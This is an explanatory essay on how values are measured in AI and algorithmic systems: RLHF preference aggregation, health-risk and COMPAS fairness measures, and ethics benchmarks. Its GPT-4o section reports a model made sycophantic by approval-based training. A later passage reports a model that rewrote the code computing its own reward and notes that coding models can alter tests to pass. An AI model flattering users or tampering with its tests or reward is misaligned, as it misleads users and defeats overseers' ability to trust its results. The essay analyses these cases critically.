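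In the Condorcet paradox, the majority's preferences form a cycle even though each rater's preferences are consistent. One person's preferences can also form a cycle, according to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), if different features decide different comparisons. For example, a patient might choose between two answers by their clarity and between the next two by their warmth.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) describes Nash learning, which drops the scores and treats training as a game between two players who each propose answers. The aim is to find a strategy that no other can beat on average. In the three-rater example, that means giving A, B and C each a third of the time. This mix reflects the votes better than any single answer would, though a hospital might not want its advice to depend on chance.

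Pooled scores can also overrule a majority when preferences are not circular. Suppose 60 raters rank three answers A, B, C and 40 rank them B, C, A. If everyone compares every pair, A wins 120 votes and B wins 140, because all 100 raters prefer B to C. B gets the top score although 60% of raters like A best. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) note in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that training on pooled choices amounts to a voting rule called the Borda count, which rewards broad support. B may be a sensible compromise, since nobody ranks it last, but a developer who pools votes this way has chosen a voting rule, perhaps without realising it.

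### Preferences are not values

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise a deeper objection, which would apply even if every rater agreed. A preference is only a ranking of one option above another. Values such as honesty and helpfulness have much more content, and people use them as reasons when they form preferences. Two patients might both choose the shorter explanation of a diagnosis, even though one already knows the subject and the other is frightened and wants to stop reading. They cast the same vote but may need very different answers to their next question.

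Preferences also change. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people have preferences at several levels and over different lengths of time, and that they form some of them while using a system. A patient may want reassurance tonight but want to know the truth over the coming year. It is unclear which preference a developer should follow. A chatbot could also get better ratings by changing what patients want, and the ratings alone would not reveal this.

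Zhi-Xuan and colleagues partly answer their own objection by noting that developers ask raters which response is more helpful or less harmful, and rarely ask what they personally want. The votes are therefore evidence about a standard, much as marks from several examiners are evidence about an essay's quality. If so, the method may be sounder than the usual phrase "learning human preferences" suggests.

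This defence works only if the raters apply roughly the same standard. Zhang and colleagues found disagreements over length and format, which suggest that raters often don't. Clearer instructions might fix some of this, but the hospital would first have to decide what it means by "helpful".

### Values without a common scale

Reducing values to a single score assumes that people can trade every value against every other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt this and give the example of someone choosing between a democratic country where they risk severe poverty and a secure country without political freedom. The person may prefer neither country without regarding them as equally good.

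If the two countries were exactly equal, an extra $100 a year in one should settle the choice. If the person is still torn, the countries were not equal. The Bradley-Terry formula cannot represent this, because it either gives two answers equal scores or scores one higher.

The objection is weaker for ordinary tasks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that people readily trade cost against quality when they buy groceries, or time against comfort when they plan a trip, and that a single score can work in these cases. For harder choices, researchers can keep a separate score for each value or use ranges that may overlap. A system that has to act must still choose what to do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a good assistant would explain the options and leave the decision to the person.

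### Whose judgments count

Somebody also has to choose the raters. Smart and colleagues found that 91% of the papers they reviewed named no particular group whose values the system should follow. Only 29 of the 94 gave the number of raters, which was usually below 100. OpenAI's researchers were unusually frank about an early model, writing that they had aligned it to the preferences of "mostly our labelers and researchers".

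Giving every rater an equal vote is a moral choice. If most raters do not notice a certain kind of insult, a model trained on their votes will learn that it is harmless. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest choosing raters from the people whom the harm would affect most, who also tend to know more about it. In some cases, developers might give all the weight to whoever objects most strongly. These rules protect minorities better than a simple majority does, but somebody still has to decide who is affected, and the second rule lets one person overrule everyone else.

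### Methods that keep the disagreement

Some researchers try to preserve the range of people's judgments instead of averaging them. Zhang and colleagues built a reward model that predicts a spread of scores for each answer, with a wider spread where people are likely to disagree. It was better at distinguishing pairs of answers that people disagreed about from pairs they agreed about, by 0.16 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

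In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) distinguish three aims for work of this kind. Suppose people ask a chatbot whether their city should have more car-free streets. Under "Overton" pluralism, it would present the range of views people support. Under "steerable" pluralism, it would answer from a perspective the user specified, such as putting access for people with limited mobility first. Under "distributional" pluralism, its answers would match public opinion, so if half the residents wanted more car-free streets, half its answers would favor them.

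A model can match the overall distribution of survey answers and still misrepresent every group. In Wu and Bodhwani's example, 80% of one group and 20% of another, equally large group choose an option. A model that reversed the two figures would match the overall 50% but be wrong by 60 percentage points about each group. Checking each group separately would reveal the error, but smaller groups have fewer survey answers to check against.

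Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, applies the same idea to testing. He compares the spread of a model's answers with the spread of answers people in different countries gave to the World Values Survey. This shows whose views a model resembles without declaring any of them correct. The method still needs a reliability check, because when Johnson asked LaMDA, a Google model from 2022, about the importance of family, small changes in wording, such as replacing "important" with "unimportant", produced quite different answers.

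A distribution of opinions also doesn't determine what a chatbot should do. If a fifth of the public holds a cruel opinion, a model that voiced it a fifth of the time would reflect public opinion accurately but give bad advice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that the people affected negotiate standards for each role an AI system plays. This again raises the question of whose judgments count, but the negotiation could at least be public.

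### What earthquakes suggest about measuring values

All these proposals assume that a measure can be both good and acceptable to the people concerned. Ohnesorge (2025) challenges that assumption in *We Should not Align Quantitative Measures with Stakeholder Values*. Many philosophers of measurement now think that scientists should settle the moral choices in a measure by consulting the people it affects. Britain's statistics office, for example, asked the public "What matters to you?" before choosing its measures of well-being. Ohnesorge replies that a scale must also pass empirical tests, and that nobody has shown that a scale built around a particular group's values can pass them.

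Early seismologists ranked earthquakes by intensity, meaning their effects at a particular place. The Rossi–Forel scale had ten levels, based on signs ranging from instrument readings to "general panic". Maps made from residents' reports helped identify dangerous areas. But nobody could say that the step from level 3 to level 5 was as large as the step from 5 to 7, and the signs did not always increase together.

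In 1935, Charles Richter introduced magnitude, a single number for the whole earthquake. It is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between the height of the largest wave on a seismograph and the height a standard shock would produce at the same distance. A wave 1,000 times the standard gives a magnitude of 3. Keiiti Aki later based a scale on the earthquake's source, multiplying the area of the fault that slipped by the distance it moved and the rigidity of the rock. Seismologists could then measure consistently across regions and instruments, and the differences between values had a physical meaning.

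Seismologists created a quantitative scale for earthquakes by changing what "earthquake size" meant. The new number described the source, while people living nearby cared about the shaking where they were. Ohnesorge infers that scientists will often have to set such concerns aside to measure something successfully. Anyone who insists on addressing those concerns may have to give up on a truly quantitative scale.

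One example cannot show that this happens "frequently", and earthquakes may be a misleading model for values. Seismologists could redefine earthquake size because a fault slips by a definite amount regardless of what anyone thinks. Nobody has found a comparable quantity for helpfulness. The argument is still a useful warning about reward scores. A developer can make "helpfulness" more precise by defining it as whatever raters choose under fixed instructions, but this may make the scores steadier without bringing them closer to what patients need.

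Ohnesorge does not think that scientists should ignore the public. Ohnesorge points out that seismologists in this century had to revive intensity scales, which are based on people's reports, to make progress in reducing earthquake risk. A hospital could likewise train its chatbot on a reward score and also keep patients' accounts of what went wrong, without combining the two into one number.

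## What has gone wrong when a measure stood in for a value?

Measures of values have failed in at least three ways. A health algorithm used across the United States measured the wrong thing from the start. In a dispute over a risk score used in American courts, the two sides used incompatible definitions of fairness. And OpenAI's measure of helpfulness became less trustworthy once the company trained a model to score well on it. In each case, the people who chose the measure had sensible reasons.

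### Health need measured by spending

Many American hospitals run programs that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are limited, so hospitals use software to find the patients who need the help most. By industry estimates, this kind of software scores about 200 million people a year.

In 2019, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the most widely used of these tools in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. Hospitals wanted to know each patient's health needs, but the algorithm predicted how much the patient's care would cost in the coming year.

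Cost was a reasonable proxy for health needs, because sicker people generally need more care and insurers keep precise records of what that care costs, while no single number measures someone's health. Hospitals also ran the programs partly to save money. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten leading algorithms, it judged them by how well they predicted costs, so the manufacturer was following standard practice. The manufacturer had also left race out of the data, which may have looked like a safeguard.

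Obermeyer and colleagues could check the algorithm unusually well because they had its inputs, its scores, its objective and the patients' later medical records. They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the program if they scored at or above the 97th percentile. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were less healthy than white patients with the same score.

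The algorithm did what it was built to do, which was to predict costs. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, care went on to cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. The manufacturer could truthfully have said that its cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups.

Hospitals and insurers spent an average of $1,801 less per year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Black patients had less surgery and fewer specialist appointments, but more emergency visits and dialysis. All the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other barriers, such as transport, work, mistrust of the health system and doctors' treatment of Black patients. Because of this lower spending, an algorithm that predicted costs accurately had to underestimate how ill Black patients were.

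The researchers estimated the effect by simulating a program that replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. Black patients' share of those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which a real program would have to predict.

In a more realistic experiment, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models that differed only in whether they predicted total costs, avoidable costs (from emergency visits and hospital stays) or the number of chronic illnesses that flared up. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

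| Target | Black patients in this group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic illnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total costs nearly doubled the share of Black patients. But the model found fewer of the most expensive patients, which matters if a hospital mainly wants to save money.

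Doctors made many of the final decisions about enrolment but corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the program, compared with about 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random.

The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on nearly 3.7 million patients. By one measure, Black patients in this group had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758, without changing the type of model or the information it used. This was a trial version, so the figure does not show how much patients' care improved.

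The number of recorded illnesses is also a proxy. Doctors can record an illness only if they see the patient, so people with poor access to care may be sicker than their records show. If records miss more illnesses among Black patients, the true gap was larger than one illness.

The case has influenced later work. In 2020, Congress asked a federal health research agency to review the use of race and ethnicity in health algorithms, according to *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias*. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* returns to the same hospital problem and examines which facts about patients an algorithm should use when its target is flawed. More information can make things worse in this situation. For example, a record of frequent specialist appointments may help predict high spending mainly because it identifies people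 with good access to care.

### Fairness in predicting reoffending

COMPAS, a tool American courts use to predict reoffending, scores defendants from 1 to 10. Its maker, Northpointe, judged fairness by whether a high-risk label was right equally often for each race. This is a natural requirement, because a judge needs a score to mean the same thing for every defendant.

ProPublica, a nonprofit news organisation, looked at the score from the side of defendants whom it wrongly classed as future criminals. Its reporters used a public records request to get the scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida, and matched them to criminal records. For their main comparison of errors, they had two years of records on 7,214 people scored before trial. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending and any score above 4 as a flag for higher risk. Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016),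 in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, reported these results:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged people who were rearrested | 63% | 59% |
| People not rearrested who had a flag | 45% | 23% |
| Rearrested people who had no flag | 28% | 48% |

The top row supports Northpointe and the other two support ProPublica. Police rearrested 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white ones, and this difference makes some conflict between the two measures unavoidable.

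The two groups of 100 in the earlier example, with 50 and 20 future reoffenders, help show why. Suppose the tool is now less accurate, closer to COMPAS. In both groups, it flags 60% of the people who will reoffend, and 60% of the people it flags do reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Will reoffend and have a flag | 30 | 12 |
| Total with a flag | 50 | 20 |
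| Have a flag but will not reoffend | 20 | 8 |
| Will not reoffend | 50 | 80 |
| False alarm rate | 20 of 50 = 40% | 8 of 80 = 10% |

People who are flagged are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, and the tool flags the same share of reoffenders in each. Yet a person who will not reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in the other group.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general formula. If *p* is the share of a group who reoffend, *v* the share of flagged people who reoffend and *c* the share of reoffenders whom the tool flags, then

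False alarm rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × c

With *v* and *c* both at 0.6, the last two terms multiply to 0.4. The first term is 1 in group A (50 divided by 50) and 0.25 in group B (20 divided by 80), so the false alarm rates are 40% and 10%. If two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect tool cannot give them the same *v*, *c* and false alarm rate.

The gap matters when a flag brings a harsher penalty. If judges added 12 months to the sentence of everyone flagged, people who would not have reoffended would serve an average of 4.8 extra months in group A and 1.2 in group B.

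If a court insisted on equal false alarm rates, the tool could cut group A's rate to 10% and keep its flags right 60% of the time, but it could then catch only 15% of that group's reoffenders. Alternatively, it could catch 60% of reoffenders in both groups with a false alarm rate of 20% in each, but its flags would then be right 75% of the time in group A (30 of 40) and only 43% in group B (12 of 28). A judge who knew this would have a reason to take group A's flags more seriously, which is the unequal treatment Northpointe's measure guards against.

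Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that estimate probabilities. They set three conditions. The score must be accurate within each group, the average score for reoffenders must be the same in both groups, and so must the average score for people who do not reoffend. A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups reoffend at the same rate. The result also applies to human judges, so replacing COMPAS with a panel of experts would not avoid it.

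Later researchers have found ways to reduce the conflict. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) shows that COMPAS could keep its detailed scores accurate within each group and still sort people into risk categories with equal error rates. However, Chouldechova's formula still applies to the categories, so "high risk" would mean different things for different groups. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) considers people who change their behaviour in response to the rule. A rule can then satisfy both measures, but unless it predicts perfectly, it must make the groups' rates of reoffending equal, which is much harder than adjusting a score.

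As in predictive policing, the proxy was also faulty, because both sides counted arrests rather than crimes. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If 40 people in each of two groups reoffended, but police caught 30 from one group and 16 from the other, the records would show almost twice as many reoffenders in the first group, even though the true numbers were equal. Nobody can tell from arrest records how much of the gap in Broward County is real.

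In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) use this point to answer critics who argue that adjusting a tool for fairness makes it less accurate, so courts will release more people who go on to commit crimes. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that a tool that gets worse at predicting arrests may not get worse at predicting crime. They are right that the usual accuracy figures cannot show whether it does. But without reliable data on who commits crimes, it is also hard to show that an adjusted tool predicts crime better.

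According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), a processing error in ProPublica's data raised the measured overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. ProPublica's figures therefore probably overstate the share of flagged people who were rearrested, but the error had little effect on the false alarm rates at the centre of its story.

Researchers still disagree about whether COMPAS treats race itself as a sign of risk. Northpointe kept the formula secret, so outsiders have had to infer it from the scores. Using methods designed to separate cause from correlation, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai conclude that race causes higher scores. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* tries to reconstruct part of the formula and finds that COMPAS need not depend on race except through age and criminal history. It also finds that a simple model using only age would be as unfair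 as COMPAS by ProPublica's definition. It therefore recommends that courts use tools whose workings anyone can inspect, since people can achieve transparency without first agreeing on what fairness means.

Northpointe defended its tool, COMPAS, which Cofone and Khern-am-nuai still describe as widely used ten years after ProPublica's investigation. But the controversy led researchers to prove which measures of fairness conflict, so a court that buys such a tool can now ask which measure the seller chose.

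### Helpfulness measured by approval

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic. A sycophantic model agrees with or flatters users even when they are wrong or unwise. The updated model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

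OpenAI wanted the model to be helpful. Its training combined several reward signals, including whether answers were correct, safe and liked by users. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was reasonable to try, because users know things about their own needs that a paid rater does not. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

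But people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably made the shift worse. Other changes, including one to how the model used its memory of past conversations, may have contributed. The company called this an early assessment and did not say how much each change mattered.

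Several checks failed to stop the release. Results from OpenAI's standard tests of behaviour generally looked good. Its safety tests focused on users who wanted to cause harm. It also tested models for deception and false statements, but mostly used those results to track progress rather than to block a launch. It had no launch test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how models should behave, explicitly discouraged it.

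OpenAI also tested the new version against the old one with a small group of users, who seemed to like it. OpenAI treated these signs of approval as confirmation that the update was an improvement. But such trials rely on thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people use the model. Because OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up ratings, the trial was not fully separate evidence.

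Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. The company weighed their doubts against the good test results and the users' approval, and decided to launch. It later called this the wrong decision.

The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, early use and feedback had made the problem clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company promised to add tests for sycophancy to its launch process and to let problems with honesty, reliability or personality block a release. It said it would block a release over such problems based on testers' judgment, even when the numbers looked good.

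This episode is an example of decoupling because OpenAI told the public that its models should not be sycophantic but had not made that rule a condition of release. OpenAI's quick reversal and detailed account of its mistakes count in its favour. Whether this was ethics washing depends mainly on how much OpenAI should have done about a risk it already knew of.

### How a small bias grows

A thumbs-up was probably a useful signal before OpenAI trained on it. Goodhart's law says that a measure can become less reliable once it is used as a target, and a simple calculation shows how a small flaw in the measure can turn into a large one.

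Suppose a model can answer a worried patient in two ways, one accurate and one merely agreeable, and starts by using each half the time. Raters choose the agreeable answer in 60% of comparisons, so it gets a slightly higher score under the usual reward model formula. If each round of training multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by 1.5, the model will give that answer 60% of the time after one round, 88% after five and 98% after ten, even though the raters only slightly preferred it. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which limits this effect but doesn't reverse it.

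*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a formal account of this process. If raters' choices in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) favour answers that accept a user's assumptions, the reward model can learn the rule that "agreement is good". Further training then encourages the language model to agree even when the assumption is false. In mathematics, for example, a sycophantic model may write a confident proof of a false statement, so people have to spend more time checking its work.

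A 2026 article in *Nature*, cited in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), reports that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. A company may reasonably want its chatbot to sound kind, but aiming for warmth may have the same side effect as aiming for approval.

In the other article, published in *Science* and cited in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic AI weakened people's intentions to act in ways that benefit others and made them more dependent on the AI. A user who comes to rely on a flattering chatbot will probably use it more, so a company that counts use as a sign of helpfulness may record the harm as a success.

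A sycophantic model exploits a human grader, but a model can also exploit a grader that is a computer program. If a coding model is rewarded when a program passes a set of tests, it can earn the reward by changing the tests instead of fixing the program. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a 2024 experiment by Anthropic researchers, trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded shortcuts, beginning with flattery. In a small fraction of later trials, the model altered the code that calculated its own reward, although nobody had trained it to do that. The experiment shows that flattery can lead to worse conduct, but it doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary training, because the researchers designed the tasks to encourage such behaviour.

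### Which failures can better measurement fix?

Better measurement helped most with the health algorithm. The manufacturer could use existing data to predict something closer to health need, and that one change of target removed most of the measured bias. Noticing the problem was harder. Anyone who checked only the cost predictions would have found little wrong, and few outside researchers get the records needed to check anything else.

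The repaired measure could still fail later. If hospitals received more money for each chronic illness they recorded, some would look harder for minor conditions, and the count would become a worse guide to who was sick. Even a sound proxy needs rechecking once people have a reason to raise it.

Better measurement could reduce the conflict in COMPAS but not remove it. If the tool in the example caught 90% of reoffenders and its flags were right 90% of the time, the false alarm rate would fall from 40% to 10% for one group and from 10% to 2.5% for the other. Real tools are far less accurate. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai put COMPAS's ceiling at about 65% accuracy, roughly what people without expertise in criminal justice achieve. Better records of who actually reoffends would also help, but a court would still have to decide which kind of unfairness it was more willing to accept.

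A court could also change what happens to people flagged as high risk, which would help those wrongly flagged more than a slightly more accurate score would. Chouldechova notes that some risk scores are used to direct extra support to people at high risk. A false alarm that leads to an unnecessary offer of job training does far less harm than one that leads to prison, so the unequal error rates would matter less.

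A better measure would help with GPT-4o only while it stayed independent of training. A test for sycophancy could have caught the April update. But if OpenAI then trained models to pass that test, the models might learn to disagree in the situations it covers and flatter people elsewhere. Keeping the test out of the training data would not fully solve this problem, because a company that builds 20 versions of a model and releases the one with the best score is still selecting for whatever the test rewards, including its errors.

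The expert testers were useful because they noticed something that nobody had written a test for. Their judgment has biases, and a company cannot easily compare one tester's unease with another's. Even so, a rule that let them delay the launch for a few days would have been a small burden on OpenAI compared with releasing the update to hundreds of millions of people and then withdrawing it.

All three kinds of failure can occur even when the reported number is true and favourable. The health algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients, COMPAS flags were right about equally often for Black and white defendants, and users liked the new GPT-4o.

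The same difficulty arises with newer systems. Michigan's prison service planned to test software that would help assign prisoners to one of five security levels, a decision previously made by panels of staff. Testing was to begin in several men's prisons in December 2026. The department said the software would improve predictions of violence by about 30%, but it did not reveal the data behind that figure, according to iXBT's *Мичиган запускает ИИ-алгоритм для сортировки заключённых по уровню опасности* (2026). The figure may be accurate, but to judge it, outsiders would need to know whether "violence" means all assaults or only those that guards reported, how the software's error rates differ between groups of prisoners, and whether guards will record incidents differently once their reports affect where prisoners live.

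## Can there be a benchmark for ethics?

Obermeyer and colleagues could improve the health algorithm because hospitals wanted to find the sickest patients, and medical records gave a fair idea of who they were. A company that wants to test whether its model is ethical has no comparable records to check it against. In *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, LaCroix and Luccioni (2022) argue that it will never have them, and that a benchmark for ethics is therefore impossible. LaCroix is the philosopher who describes alignment as a problem of delegation, and Alexandra Sasha Luccioni is a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face.

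Their argument has five steps:

1. A benchmark needs correct answers to compare a model's answers with.
2. Researchers often test models on moral dilemmas, which philosophers design to have no right answer.
3. Surveys can supply answers, but only about what people think is right.
4. Anyone who treats those answers as correct assumes moral realism, the view that there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks. Philosophers dispute this.
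5. Even if there are moral facts, no test can cover all the rare situations that a system may meet.

LaCroix and Luccioni take no position on whether moral realism is true. They argue that an ethics benchmark has nothing to measure if realism is false, and that rare situations would still make the benchmark fail if realism is true. In their 2022 draft, they called it "incoherent" to ask how ethical a model's decisions are. In the revised version published in 2025, they softened this to "question-begging (at best) and incoherent (at worst)", but still concluded that a benchmark is impossible.

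### What dilemmas are for

The best-known moral dilemma is the trolley problem, which Philippa Foot introduced in 1967 and Judith Jarvis Thomson later extended. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one version, you can pull a lever to send it down a side track, where it will kill one person. In another, you can stop it only by pushing a heavy person off a footbridge into its path.

A utilitarian, who judges actions by their consequences, would act in both cases because one death is better than five. A follower of Kant would at least refuse to push, because pushing uses a person merely as a means. Most people say they would pull the lever but not push.

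Philosophers compare the two cases to find out what makes them feel different. Foot's real subject was abortion, and trolleys helped because few readers already have strong opinions about them. Benchmark designers who marked "pull the lever" as correct would be taking a side in the argument that the dilemma was meant to start. Yet LaCroix and Luccioni quote several researchers who propose using dilemmas this way. One would say that a robot successfully implements ethics if it resolves a dilemma "in a particular manner".

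### The Moral Machine

The largest collection of answers to such dilemmas comes from an online game about self-driving cars. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, showed players a car with failed brakes that had to kill one of two groups, each with one to five characters. Players clicked the outcome they preferred. The game launched in June 2016 and collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Awad and colleagues report over 2.3 million players.

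Each session had 13 dilemmas. One was entirely random, and the others tested six preferences twice each: humans or pets, more or fewer lives, young or old, men or women, fit or unfit, and high or low social status. The game also randomly varied which group would die if the car stayed on course, whether one group was inside the car, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. This design let the researchers estimate the effect of each factor separately, although there were about 26 million possible dilemmas.

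Players most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The probability of sparing younger characters was 0.49 higher than that of sparing older ones, so players chose the young about three times in four. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* lists preferences for law-abiding people, people of high status, people of healthy weight and women as the next strongest. Players slightly preferred to spare pedestrians over passengers and to let the car stay on course.

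Countries fell into three broad clusters. Players in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, had a much weaker preference for saving the young. Those in the Southern cluster, which includes Latin America and France, had a stronger preference for saving the young and women. In countries with more economic inequality, players favoured high-status characters more strongly. These differences are interesting as sociology, but it is hard to see them as evidence about whom a car should save.

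Awad and colleagues described the three strongest preferences as building blocks for discussion, and wrote that public opinion should not necessarily decide policy. They also warned that their players had chosen to take part and probably resembled internet users interested in technology more than the general public. The dilemmas were unrealistic too, since they left no uncertainty about who everyone was or who would die.

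The Moral Machine researchers hoped that communities would decide what is right and then make machines "unerringly follow these moral preferences". LaCroix and Luccioni point out that several of them also used the survey data to propose a voting-based system for ethical decisions, which treats people's answers as a guide to what cars ought to do.

### Scoring a car against the average

Suppose a regulator builds a benchmark from these results, counting the majority's choice as correct. In 100 dilemmas the two groups differ only in age, and in another 100 they differ only in social status. A car that always kills the old to spare the young, and the homeless person to spare the executive, scores 100%. A car that ignores age and status and always stays on course scores about 50%, because the game randomly places one of the two groups in its path.

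The car with the lower score would be following official ethical guidance. In 2017, a German government commission published rules for self-driving cars that prohibit choosing between people based on personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues acknowledge this conflict but do not say that the commission was wrong. They say that policymakers who side with it will have to explain themselves when a car kills a child.

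The regulator would also have to decide whose majority counts. If a car must hit either one child or two old people, most players might save the child in one country and the two old people in another. A worldwide average would depend heavily on where the game was popular. The countries that Awad and colleagues compared had between 101 and 448,125 players each. If every player counted equally, the largest group would have over 4,000 times the weight of the smallest.

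A later paper, *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences*, used the data to measure how closely players' choices followed different moral theories. It left out social status, gender and fitness because the theories make no distinctions on those grounds. If the majority's choices set the score, a car that ignored these traits would lose points.

LaCroix and Luccioni imagine a carmaker that trains a car on the Moral Machine data, gets a high score on the same data and advertises the car as more ethical than a competitor's. The score would be accurate, but it would show only that the car's choices match those of Moral Machine players. The company might also have a financial reason to prefer a different ethic, because customers might rather buy a car that always protected them, even if the right thing to do were to swerve into a barrier and kill the passenger.

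### Does a benchmark need moral facts?

This is a good argument against the carmaker's advertisement, but a less convincing one against the possibility of any benchmark, because a test can have correct answers without anyone believing in moral facts. Driving examiners can mark whether a learner keeps to the left in Britain, though this is only a convention. A regulator could likewise measure how often a car follows the German rules, and the result would be a fact about the car whether or not the rules were morally right.

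LaCroix and Luccioni consider a version of this objection in the 2025 text. Unicorns do not exist, but a computer can still learn to tell pictures of unicorns from pictures of horses, so perhaps a model could be tested on morality even if there were no moral facts. They reply that the pictures are real and people agree about what a unicorn looks like, while without moral facts there can be no accurate data on morality itself, only on preferences, values or conventions. They accept that it might be possible to benchmark social conventions, but say that researchers who use the word "ethics" seem to be aiming at something more objective.

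The disagreement is therefore narrower than the word "impossible" suggests. Both sides can accept a benchmark that tests whether a car follows the German rules, as long as nobody calls its score a measure of how ethical the car is.

Some forms of moral anti-realism still allow for correct moral answers. Emotivism and error theory do not, since emotivists think that "murder is wrong" expresses a feeling and is neither true nor false, and error theorists think that all such claims are false. But under moral relativism, an action can be right for one culture and wrong for another. *The Relativistic Car* applies this to self-driving cars. If Germans and Japanese disagreed about sparing the young, a relativist could accept that each group was right in its own country, while a universalist would have to say that at least one was wrong. A relativist could therefore have an ethics benchmark with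 a different set of answers for each country.

For a moral realist, the difficulty is finding out what the moral facts are. Wide agreement is some evidence, but most people can be wrong. In many places two centuries ago, a benchmark based on majority opinion would have marked a model down for condemning slavery.

Some people think that certain values cannot be measured. Rathje (2024), in *Learning When Not to Measure*, draws on Kant's view that a person's worth is "beyond measure", so nobody may trade one life against others as if they were goods. Yet Rathje wants developers to test whether models understand this. A model should compare quantities when it shares out resources, for example, but not when it decides whose life matters. Developers can count how often a model treats human worth as measurable without measuring human worth themselves.

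### Moral questions that are not dilemmas

Most moral questions are much easier than the trolley problem. People don't need a theory of ethics to know that a hospital chatbot should not invent a test result to end a conversation. Several benchmarks, including the ETHICS dataset, label cases like this as right or wrong.

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared models' judgments of detailed real-life dilemmas with people's. The judgments matched fairly well when people widely agreed, but when people were divided, the models failed to reflect the range of opinion. The models also relied on a narrower set of values than people did.

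Benchmark designers can use easy cases, whose answers almost everyone accepts, but if every model gets them right, the test cannot show which model is better. Harder cases would separate the models, but people disagree about the answers.

A benchmark could mark a model's reasoning instead of its verdict. A philosophy lecturer can mark essays on the trolley problem without deciding whether to pull the lever, because a good essay notices what is at stake and weighs it sensibly. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier tests for concentrating on verdicts and for telling the model in advance which features of each case matter morally. They propose testing whether a model can find those features, weigh them, explain why they matter, reach a coherent judgment and recognise when it needs more information.

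### The case for moral benchmarks

Some philosophers and AI researchers defend moral benchmarks while criticising the current ones. In February 2026, researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities published a plan in *Nature* for testing moral competence, the ability to give acceptable answers for the right reasons. They think existing tests cannot prove that a model has this ability. According to UAB, one of the universities involved, the researchers also think better tests would provide key evidence on whether a model is safe to use, for instance in allocating organ transplants.

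*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises three difficulties. A model may be repeating its training data instead of reasoning, many considerations affect a moral judgment at once, and the same model can answer from incompatible moral points of view. These are hard problems, but the plan treats them as problems of test design.

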